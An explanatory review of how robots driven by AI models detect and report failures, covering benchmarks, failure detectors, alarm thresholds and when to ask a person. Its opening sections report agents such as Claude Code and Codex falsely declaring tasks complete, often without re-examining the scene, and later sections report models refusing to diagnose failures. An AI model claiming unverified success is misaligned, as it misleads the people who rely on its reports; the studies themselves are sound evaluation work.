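In some robots, the language model that controls the robot also judges whether the task is complete. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated tasks, including setting a table and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate program scored the outcome, but the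 agent never saw the score.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes that ended with a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims of completion that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended with a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The last two rows show the same false claims as shares of different totals. In 100 episodes, Claude Code claimed to have completed the task about 95 times, and about 25 of those claims were false. About 30 episodes failed, so about 25 of the 30 failures ended with a false claim. An agent meant to ask for help after failing would not have asked in those 25.

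The agents often had enough evidence to tell that their claims were false. After the episodes, the researchers gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the instruction and the last images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims as false and 80.9% of Codex's, even though Codex runs on the same model. In one episode, Codex reported that a domino had fallen over and still declared the chain of dominoes finished. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

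The comparison covers 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image and one at which neither agent had succeeded. On the other 23, the judge accepted more than 95% of each agent's true completions, so it wasn't just rejecting everything. Because the judge ran only after each episode ended, the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have repaired their mistakes if they had received its verdict in time.

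Agents in other tests had similar trouble. In *RoboARCade* (2026), between 33% and 63% of agents' claims to have completed a task were false, depending on the model and how it controlled the robot. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The agents had difficulty judging whether a task was complete, as well as aligning and holding objects.

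Agents also make the reverse error of not reporting that they have finished a task. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. A robot with this fault might ask for help with a task it has already finished.

### Why checked steps do not add up to a finished task

Bai and colleagues tested whether telling agents which steps have failed helps them. They added postcondition checks for grasping and placing, based only on the robot's own measurements and camera data. The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases (97.3% for grasps and 80.0% for placements). The researchers then ran 60 episodes without the checks, 60 in which the agent received a report of each failed action, and 60 in which the software also retried the action.

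| Condition | Successful episodes | Failed episodes that ended with a claim of completion |
|---|---:|---:|
| No checks | 73.3% | 87.5% (14 of 16) |
| Failed actions reported | 73.3% | 81.2% (13 of 16) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 66.7% | 75.0% (15 of 20) |

The fall from 87.5% to 81.2% is a difference of one episode. The percentage fell further with retries, but only because more episodes failed; the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15. Only 2 of the 32 retries recovered from a failed grasp. The experiment had too few failures to rule out a modest benefit from reporting, but it showed no sign of a large one.

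The planning formalism helps to explain why. After skill *A*ᵢ, a check confirms that the facts in Add(*A*ᵢ) are true at that moment. The task requires something else, namely that every fact in the goal *G* is true in the final state:

*G* ⊆ *s*_final.

A fact that was true after one step can become false during another. Suppose the robot puts the bowl on the shelf and the check passes. Its arm then pushes the bowl off while placing the mug. The check for the mug also passes, because that step's postcondition doesn't include the bowl.

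A goal can also require something that no single step establishes. In one *RUIBench* task, the robot has to line up dominoes so that they knock each other over. Each domino can pass its own check by standing upright even if the gaps between them are too wide. On a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and wrongly declared the task complete. Some goals also include rules about how the robot reaches the result. The Tower of Hanoi task requires every move to be legal, and a picture of the finished tower doesn't show whether they all were.

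The plan itself may also be wrong. For example, a robot that mistakenly takes "the bowl" to mean the mug can still pass every check it has set for itself.

Errors in the checks also add up, because a robot that treats a task as verified after passing every check relies on all of them being right. If each placement check is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that three checks are all right is 0.8³, or about 51%.

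A robot therefore needs a separate check of the whole task. *Capek 0.5* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to make the two judgements separately. The model judges whether an action produced its result from a short stretch of images around that action, and how much of the task is complete from images running from the start of the task to the present. The kitchen robot could similarly look at the whole shelf again before reporting that it has finished.

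### Policies that carry on with an empty gripper

A policy that outputs only movements can continue as if a failed step had worked, even though it never reports that the step is complete. In *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one policy fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Another policy, told to open a drawer, never grips it but still makes a placing motion near a plate. The researchers present these as examples and don't report how common this behavior is.

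The researchers measured how well policies recover from their own mistakes. They let several policies attempt 130 tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and collected 2,178 situations in which a policy's own action had gone wrong but the task was still possible. Six policies then had to finish the tasks from these situations, which the researchers sorted into four levels. The last column of the table below gives the range of the six policies' results, each averaged over four groups of tasks.

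| Level | What the robot has to do | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Repeat the action, because nothing important has changed | 15–48% |
| 2 | Adapt the action, for example because the object has shifted | 15–26% |
| 3 | First restore the object, for example by righting a displaced bowl | 10–16% |
| 4 | First deal with another object that now blocks the task | 0–5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better policies, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO tests but in only 23.0% of the recovery tests, averaged over the same four groups. A high score on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a policy does after a mistake.

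Low recovery rates don't prove that the policies failed to detect their mistakes. A policy might respond to the changed scene but lack the skill to grasp a bowl lying on its side. A policy can also recover from a level 1 failure without checking anything, simply by reaching for the bowl on the table as it would at the start of any task.

The results of two changes suggest that information about the outcome helps. Recovery improved when the policies carried out fewer movements before looking again, with 4 movements working better than 32. Giving OpenVLA-OFT earlier images along with the current one raised its average from 23.0% to 26.8%, perhaps because it could then compare the scene before and after the failure. Earlier images helped the policy GR00T N1.5 less, raising its average from 17.8% to 18.9%.

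Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries by remote control, but adding these to the ordinary training data had a limited effect. GR00T's recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks hardly changed (86.5% to 87.2%). OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, while its success rate on ordinary tasks slipped from 97.1% to 96.6%. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on ordinary tasks, but GR00T still failed more than one attempt in eight. Training on recoveries from recorded failures did little to help GR00T with the failures it ran into during ordinary tasks.

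### What postconditions miss

A planner assumes that a skill changes only the facts in its Add and Del lists. A postcondition check tests only some of those facts, so it misses side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass while putting a bowl on the shelf, the check that the bowl is on the shelf still passes. The level 4 situations in *LIBERO-Recover* show how such a side effect can cause the next failure. In one, a bowl stands between the gripper and a wine bottle, and the policy keeps reaching for the bottle and pushing into the bowl.

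Designers can write the condition so that it also forbids side effects. One *RUIBench* task requires the robot to put a particular doll to bed without moving any other doll. This works for a few dolls on a table. In a kitchen, a rule that nothing else may move would raise an alarm whenever the robot brushed against a tea towel, and a list of forbidden changes would be incomplete.

A badly written condition can be too loose or too strict. "An object is on the shelf" is too loose because the mug also satisfies it. Conditions that software derives from examples tend to be too strict. Mitrevski and colleagues use a vision-language model to describe successful runs of a skill step by step, and a language model to condense the descriptions into a graph of expected stages. They warn that a limited set of successful runs doesn't include every valid way of doing the task, so someone has to validate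 the conditions before they are used. If the robot held the bowl by its left rim in every recorded run, the monitor might treat a good grip on the right rim as a failure.

How much information the judge receives also matters. The judge in *FEIJOA* receives only the claim, which protects it from the first model's assumptions about how the step went. But if the first model has chosen the wrong bowl, the claim is about the wrong bowl, and the judge may correctly confirm it. The monitor that Periasami and colleagues built also receives the person's original instruction, so it might detect that the contract doesn't fit the request, although none of their five tests used a wrong contract.

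Some effects don't appear in any sensor reading. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can control a simulated body, includes no check for stepping backwards, because the space behind the body is outside the camera's view. In *RUIBench*, a final image can't show whether the robot played the right tune on a xylophone. Other effects are visible but too small to judge. When the robot folds a T-shirt, an error of 2 centimetres covers only about eight pixels in the main camera's image.

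In such cases the correct verdict is "uncertain", and a judge biased towards reporting success will hide the problem. The robot can sometimes look from another angle or use another sensor. It can also monitor its own policy for signs of trouble, which requires no written postcondition. If neither helps, it may take a person to tell whether the step worked.

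## Detecting failures from the robot's own signals

A postcondition check works only if a person or a model has stated what should be true after a skill runs. Many learned policies have no such statement, but the robot can still look for signs of trouble in its camera images, the movements its policy proposes and the values inside the policy's network. A runtime failure detector turns such data into a score and raises an alarm when the score gets too high.

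Wan and colleagues compare about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour by two properties. Availability is how easily, early and often a verdict can be obtained, and credibility is how informative a high score is about the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises. A person's verdict takes a lot of effort to obtain but bears directly on the task. Signals from inside the policy take almost no effort to obtain, but they describe the policy and so relate only indirectly to the task.

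### Unfamiliar observations

Policies often fail in situations unlike their training data, so a detector can measure how unfamiliar the current images are. One method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change. Engineers train the predictor network *f* to reproduce the target's output on observations from successful runs. The score for a new observation *o* is the distance between the two outputs:

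*s*(*o*) = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖.

The outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ more on new ones. This method requires no examples of failure, which are hard to collect and never cover everything that can go wrong.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with eight others. The paper's own score, logpZO, was the most consistent. It uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. The network tends to map unfamiliar observations far from zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero. In one simulated task, the score jumped when a square nut slipped out of the gripper.

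Scores like these miss failures that look familiar. If the training data include many images of a mug in the gripper, picking up the mug instead of the bowl won't raise the score much. A new tablecloth might raise it, even if the policy still works with the tablecloth there.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

Many policies generate each action chunk from random noise, so running the policy twice on the same images gives two different chunks. If the chunks would move the robot in different directions, the policy is not producing a consistent movement. A related method, STAC, compares successive chunks where they overlap in time. STAC can be slow. Xu and colleagues sampled 256 chunks at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

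A wide spread among sampled chunks doesn't always mean the robot is failing. For example, a robot might sample ten chunks for moving its gripper past a mug. If five pass 10 centimetres to the left and five pass 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres, although all ten avoid the mug. If the ten are spaced evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, the variance is only 33 square centimetres, but some of them hit the mug.

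Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy. They divide the range of movements into bins and compute

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in bin *i*. With bins 2 centimetres wide, the two clear routes give log 2, or about 0.7, and the even spread gives log 10, or about 2.3. Entropy correctly ranks the even spread as more uncertain.

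FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the observations are unfamiliar and the entropy of the policy's sampled actions is high. It requires both because a policy can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and its samples can vary harmlessly if people demonstrated the task in different ways. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER detected failures more accurately and earlier than the methods it was compared with. But entropy and other measures of disagreement can't reveal a policy that makes the same mistake in every sample.

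### A classifier on the policy's internal features

Engineers can also let a classifier learn what trouble looks like. *SAFE* (2025) takes the numbers in a VLA's last layer, just before they become movements, and feeds them to a small network trained on successful and failed runs. In one version, the score at step *t* is

*s*ₜ = Σ *σ*(*g*(*e*ᵢ)), summed over steps *i* = 1 to *t*,

where *e*ᵢ is the list of internal numbers at step *i*, *g* is the small network and *σ* squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The score climbs quickly while the run resembles earlier failures. The training data need only a label for whether each run succeeded, and computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

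The researchers hoped the classifier would also work on tasks it had not seen, because failures in different tasks sometimes produced similar internal numbers. They measured how well it did on those tasks with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 50% if the classifier were guessing.

| Policy and setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
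|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO simulator | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO simulator | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv simulator | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The real arm performed 13 varied tasks, and the researchers suspect that its failures had less in common with one another. The classifier may miss a failure unlike any in its training data. It also needs recorded failures to train on, and engineers have to train a new classifier for each policy.

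To measure warning time, the researchers had people mark when they would have stepped in. The detector often raised its alarm before then. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after only one time step, when the arm had hardly moved, so the score probably reflected a difficult starting scene or task rather than a mistake. *FailureSpot* (2026), a newer detector, is also tested on individual time steps, which shows whether it can locate the moment a run goes wrong.

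### Lack of progress

A robot that has frozen above a bowl may see a familiar scene and keep predicting the same tiny movement, so the sign of failure is that nothing changes. A progress detector estimates how much of the task is complete and raises an alarm if the estimate stalls. In one method for building the estimator, described by Wan and colleagues, people watch recorded runs and draw a curve from 0 to 1 showing how much of the task is complete, and a model trained on these curves scores further recordings.

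Progress detectors tend to raise alarms late, because they have to wait to distinguish a pause from a stall. The people who labelled failures for *SAFE* likewise marked a failure a few seconds after a policy froze, since it might still have recovered. Römer and colleagues similarly object that vision-language models that monitor progress raise an alarm only after an error has become visible. Progress detectors also miss steady progress towards the wrong goal, such as carrying the mug smoothly to the shelf, unless they take the instruction into account.

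A time limit is the crudest progress detector, and it can make a test misleading. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last the longest, and a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* therefore compared scores at the same step in all runs of a task.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold from past successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a simple version based on the highest score in each run. Suppose the kitchen robot has picked up the bowl successfully nine times, with these highest scores:

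0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52.

Its engineers will accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, so they set the threshold at 0.52. If a tenth successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of ranking first and exceeding 0.52.

In general, with *n* successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of the highest scores, where

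*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9. For a rate of 5%, the engineers need at least 19 runs, because with fewer *k* would be larger than *n*. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on real robots, but in some tests they had only 12 to 14 successful runs for this step. With 14 runs, even the highest observed score guarantees only a rate of 1 in 15, or about 7%.

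A single threshold ignores the fact that scores normally change during a run. *SAFE*, FIPER and Xu and colleagues' detectors use one that varies over time:

*δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *h* *w*ₜ.

The software uses some of the successful runs to calculate the average score *μ*ₜ and a typical spread *w*ₜ at each step. In each of the remaining successful runs, it finds the largest rise above the average, measured in units of the spread. It then picks *h* from these values as in the example above.

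Varying the threshold over time can make alarms come much earlier. In a simulated task in which successful runs took 151 steps on average, STAC raised its alarm after an average of 352 steps with a constant threshold and 119 with a time-varying one.

The threshold can also come from human interventions. According to Wan and colleagues, HG-DAgger uses the situations in which a human driver took over to calibrate a threshold on the policy's uncertainty.

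### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits how often successful runs cause false alarms, but it doesn't set a minimum for the share of failures the detector catches. In the bowl example, random scores would satisfy the guarantee and catch about 10% of failures. The limit also applies only on average, so one kind of task may cause far more false alarms than another.

Above all, the new runs have to resemble the calibration runs. When the *SAFE* researchers calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five settings. Xu and colleagues changed the conditions for a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. With the old thresholds, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including successful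 ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating can help, but it requires successful runs under the new conditions.

With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. An engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect lower accuracy.

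*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares a detector like *SAFE* for changed conditions by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real Franka arm, the extra runs raised the F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds, from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. But more than half of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.73 with π0, higher than the improved detector, and 0.77 with π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

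### Policies that are consistently wrong

In *RESETTLE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector can identify failures using only the disagreement between a policy's sampled actions. Their software samples two action chunks at each decision and raises an alarm if the difference between them exceeds a threshold twice in a row. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the differences on the policy's training data.

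| Policy | Simulated test | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QwenPI | LIBERO-Plus, seven kinds of change | 78–100% | 9–43% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Plus, seven kinds of change | 42–75% | 8–13% |
| LDA | RoboCasa Tabletop | 47% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | Meta-World | 24% | 8% |

Disagreement is a strong sign of failure for QwenPI and a weak one for LDA, and it misses three quarters of SmolVLA's failures. The 95th percentile threshold applies to single decisions, so it doesn't limit false alarms to 5% of runs. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a run with 40 decisions would have about a 9% chance of exceeding it twice in a row. The false alarm rate was highest, at 43%, when the researchers added noise to the sensor data.

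The researchers also examined seven failures in which QwenPI never triggered an alarm. In one, the policy put the butter down outside the basket. In others, it grasped the wrong object, did something the instruction didn't call for, or kept going after a bowl caught on a drawer. Another failure began when the robot knocked a bowl out of place while putting cream cheese into it. The policy was consistently wrong, so the two samples stayed too similar to trigger an alarm. These cases are illustrations the researchers selected, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

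A person would want a robot to ask about unexpected behaviour such as grasping the wrong object or departing from the instruction. A robot that asks only when its samples disagree would ask about an awkward grip on the right bowl but not about a confident grip on the wrong one. FIPER also requires unfamiliar observations, which reduces false alarms but can't catch these confident mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest adding signals for progress, contact, grasp outcome and object identity. Checking the object's identity means comparing it with the request, which brings back much of the work of writing a postcondition.

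After an alarm, the software in this system tries to recover without calling a person. It discards the waiting movements, finds the most similar image in a successful demonstration, makes one movement towards the robot's position in that image, and returns control to the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised QwenPI's success rate from 80.2% to 84.6%. Recovering too often can do harm. When the researchers lowered the alarm threshold to the 85th percentile, the success rate with noisy sensor data was 79.5%, compared with 86.2% without any recovery.

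### When most alarms are false

At the *FRAMES* monitor's error rates, about four alarms in ten would be false if one skill in ten failed. When failures are rarer, most alarms can be false. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 skills and 50 of them fail. The detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes:

- 0.90 × 50 = 45 real alarms
- 0.10 × 950 = 95 false alarms

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are real. In general, if a share *p* of skills fail, the detector catches a share *c* of failures and it flags a share *f* of successes, the share of alarms that are real is

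*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Many tests hide this problem because failures are far more common in them than in ordinary use. *SAFE*'s test on the real arm had 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. With equal numbers of successes and failures, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A robot that asked for help at every alarm would interrupt people 140 times, 95 of them when nothing was wrong, and would still miss five failures. If each request took half a minute, people would spend 70 minutes answering, about 48 of them on false alarms.

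An alarm still raises the chance that a given skill has failed from 5% to 32%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6% (5 in 860). An alarm is therefore a good reason to look again, but not necessarily a good enough reason to interrupt someone.

The table shows how the result depends on the detector and on how often the robot fails.

| Failures per 1,000 skills | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarms | Real alarms |
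|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 90% | 10% | 260 | 69% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 140 | 32% |
| 50 | 81% | 1% | 50 | 81% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% |

The third row shows the effect of requiring two detectors to agree, assuming each has the original rates and their errors are independent. The robot would make about 50 requests instead of 140 but miss four or five more failures. Detectors that monitor the same policy are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

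A robot that improves through correction fails less often over time, as in the last row. When only 10 skills in 1,000 fail, the same detector raises 11 false alarms for every real one, so the detector's threshold has to change along with the policy. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a multi-robot system that relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve.

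## Deciding whether to act, check a sensor or ask a person

Suppose the bowl slips out of the kitchen robot's gripper, and a check confirms that the grasp has failed but not why. The robot should squeeze harder if its grip was too weak, but lift differently if the bowl is heavier than expected. It can act on its best guess, check another sensor or interrupt a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) compares the expected costs of these options and tests whether vision-language models choose well among them.

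### The threshold for asking

Pathak and Krishna measure every cost in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over. If *p* is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting on it has an expected cost of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*.

A question costs 3, for the person's interrupted attention. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a vague answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague answer the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore has an expected cost of

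3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*.

Acting and asking have equal expected costs when 11 − 10*p* = 6 − 1.5*p*, which gives *p* = 5/8.5, or about 0.59. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

If a question costs *c* instead of 3, the threshold becomes (8 − *c*)/8.5:

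| Price of a question | Ask if *p* is below |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 8 or more | Never ask |

At a price of 8, even a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong gains nothing by asking, because both options cost 11.

The threshold depends on how good the robot's own diagnosis is, which can be much worse than the evidence allows. If the force sensor clearly shows that the grip was too weak but the robot can't interpret the reading, *p* is still low and the robot should ask. The calculation also covers only the current failure, so it undervalues a question whose answer would help the robot avoid a later one.

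### What each sensor reveals about a failure

Researchers don't know for certain why a real grasp failed, so they can't check a robot's diagnosis against the true cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore caused failures on purpose in the LIBERO simulator. They took a scripted pick-and-place routine that normally succeeded at least 95% of the time and changed one thing in each attempt, such as the object's weight. They kept 2,200 failures of each of three kinds, then trained small classifiers to identify the cause from the sensor data.

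| Kind of failure | Causes the researchers introduced | Data | Accuracy | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grasp: the object slips during the lift | Weak grip, heavier object, slippery surface | Force data | 98.6% | Not applicable |
| Grasp | The same | Images | 54.5% | 50.6% |
| Detection: the robot can't find the object | Object hidden, absent or called by an unknown name; dim light | Images | 91.0% | 81.3% |
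| Placement: the robot can't put the object down | Container closed, full or out of reach | Images | 99.8% | 60.5% |

The researchers accepted a score only if it passed several checks. Accuracy had to fall to chance when they scrambled the labels. If it didn't, the data contained some accidental clue to the label. Accuracy also had to hold up from camera angles that the classifier had not seen in training. The score for placement failures did not pass this second check. One cause of these failures moves the container, so the classifier had learned the container's position in the image, which changes with the camera angle.

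The force data were almost enough to identify the cause of a grasp failure. Images were only moderately better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 35% of the time. The gap is partly due to the simulator, whose images don't show the effects of grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show the arm sagging under a heavy object.

### Models that ignore the price of a question

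Pathak and Krishna then tested six open vision-language models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each model received eight images from a failed attempt and a list of possible causes, ending with "cannot be determined". On grasp failures, no model beat the 40% it would have scored on the test set by always naming the most common cause. On detection failures, the best model reached 42% when it had to name a cause, whereas a small classifier had reached 91%.

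Three of the models refused to name a cause for most failures, choosing "cannot be determined" instead. To test whether this was caution or an effect of the option's position, the researchers moved it to the top of the list. Qwen2.5-VL's refusals fell from 100% to between 3% and 6% on grasp failures, and from 78% to 0% on detection failures. On 33 of 35 grasp failures, it chose whichever option came second. Cosmos-Reason2's refusals on detection failures fell from 94% to 3%. On grasp failures, however, Cosmos-Reason2 and the related Cosmos3-Nano refused nearly every time wherever the option was listed, so the order of the list doesn't explain all the refusals.

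The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

The next test gave the models the costs and let them either name a cause or ask one question. A model that is right about 32% of the time on grasp failures should always ask if a question costs less than about 5.3, and never if it costs more. The table shows what the models did on grasp failures. The extra cost is a model's average cost per failure minus that of the better fixed rule (always ask or never ask). Its margin of error is between 1.1 and 1.8.

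| Model | Asked at price 3 | Asked at price 10 | Extra cost at price 3 | Extra cost at price 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Better fixed rule | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 86% | 86% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3 | 86% | 77% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Pixtral | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 23% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

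No model came close to switching from asking to acting as the penalty for asking rose. Including the rule in the prompt didn't solve the problem. When prompted to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold, Cosmos-Reason2 asked about only 11% of grasp failures, because it estimated that chance at 100%. Qwen2.5-VL still asked every time.

Pathak and Krishna conclude that the model's confidence should not determine whether the robot acts or asks. They suggest that engineers stage failures of each kind before a robot goes into service, measure how often the model diagnoses them correctly, and use the formula to choose between acting and asking. The engineers would have to measure again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs changed.

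### Reading a sensor before asking a person

Some of the wrong diagnoses came from missing data. When the researchers replaced the images with a ten-line text summary of the force data, four of the six models correctly diagnosed between 46% and 54% of grasp failures. Qwen2.5-VL needed both the summary and the images to reach 51%. Cosmos-Reason2 stayed at 29% with or without the images, although its developers built it for physical reasoning.

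The researchers set the cost of reading the force data at 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL, the expected costs on a grasp failure are then roughly:

- Act at once: 11 − 10 × 0.32 = 7.8
- Read the force data, then act: 0.5 + 11 − 10 × 0.51 = 6.4
- Ask at a price of 3: 6 − 1.5 × 0.32 = 5.5
- Ask at a price of 6: 9 − 1.5 × 0.32 = 8.5

Qwen2.5-VL should therefore ask a person when the penalty for asking is 3 and read the force data when it is 6. The same switch makes sense for three of the other models, but not for Cosmos-Reason2, which can't use the text, or for Llama 3.2, whose accuracy falls from 54% to 31% when it receives the images along with the text.

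Interpreting the force data more accurately would change the decision more than lowering the penalty for asking. If the robot passed the data to the small classifier, which is right 98.6% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.5 + 11 − 9.86, or about 1.6. With Qwen2.5-VL, asking would have an expected loss of about 2.5 even with no penalty for the question itself, because some answers are vague or wrong. The robot should therefore not ask at all for these simulated grasp failures. On a real robot the classifier would probably do worse, since a grasp can fail for more than three reasons.

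A sensor check can also help before the robot knows whether anything has failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 skills, the detector raised 140 alarms, of which 45 were real. Asking a person about every alarm would cost 140 × 3 = 420. If a sensor check costing 0.5 could identify the false alarms perfectly, checking all 140 alarms and asking only about the 45 real ones would cost 70 + 135 = 205.

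### How much an answer helps

When the models did ask, one answer made a large difference. For the four models whose results Pathak and Krishna report, the final diagnosis was right in 70% to 81% of the cases in which the model asked. The answers came from a script that named the true cause 80% of the time, so these figures mostly reflect the script's reliability.

The script also used nearly the same words as the list of causes. Its answer for a heavy object was "that one is heavier than it looks". The researchers replayed the answers in wording closer to what a bystander might use, such as a remark that the arm was trembling during the lift. Indirect answers hinted at the cause through an observation, and narrative answers described what had happened without identifying the cause.

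| Model | Answer in the list's words | Indirect answer | Narrative answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 77.1% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.7% | 68.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 75.3% | 69.1% | 65.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos3-Nano lost much of the benefit. For example, when told that only half of the object was visible, one model concluded that the instruction used a name the robot didn't recognize.

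A wrong repair adds 10 more to the robot's penalty than a right one, and a question adds 3, so asking is worthwhile only if it raises the robot's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. Without help, Cosmos3-Nano was right on 31% of grasp failures and 39% of detection failures. The indirect answers raised its accuracy to 48%, a gain of less than 20 percentage points, so asking increased the total penalty.

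The models' questions were narrow too. Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, whose questions the researchers examined in detail, never simply asked what had gone wrong. They mostly asked the person to confirm a cause they already favoured, even after answering that the cause could not be determined. The script's answers didn't depend on how the question was worded, so the study doesn't show whether better questions would have led to better answers.

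All of these results come from a simulator, with only 35 or 36 test failures of each kind. That sample is large enough to establish that refusals fell from 100% to 3%, but not to rank models that differ by a few points. The study also didn't test the largest commercial models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them, but on instructions rather than failures. Its dataset has 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none in view. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best but questioned or declined only 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so for 16.5%. A better prompt raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6%. Because the dataset has no instructions that the robot should simply follow, this rate alone doesn't show whether the prompt also made the model question ordinary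 requests.

### Asking what the person meant

A robot can also ask for help before anything has failed, when an instruction has several plausible meanings. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential method for this, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

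KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and KnowNo keeps those that score above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options 0.05 each. With a threshold of 0.20, both bowls remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scored 0.90, the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

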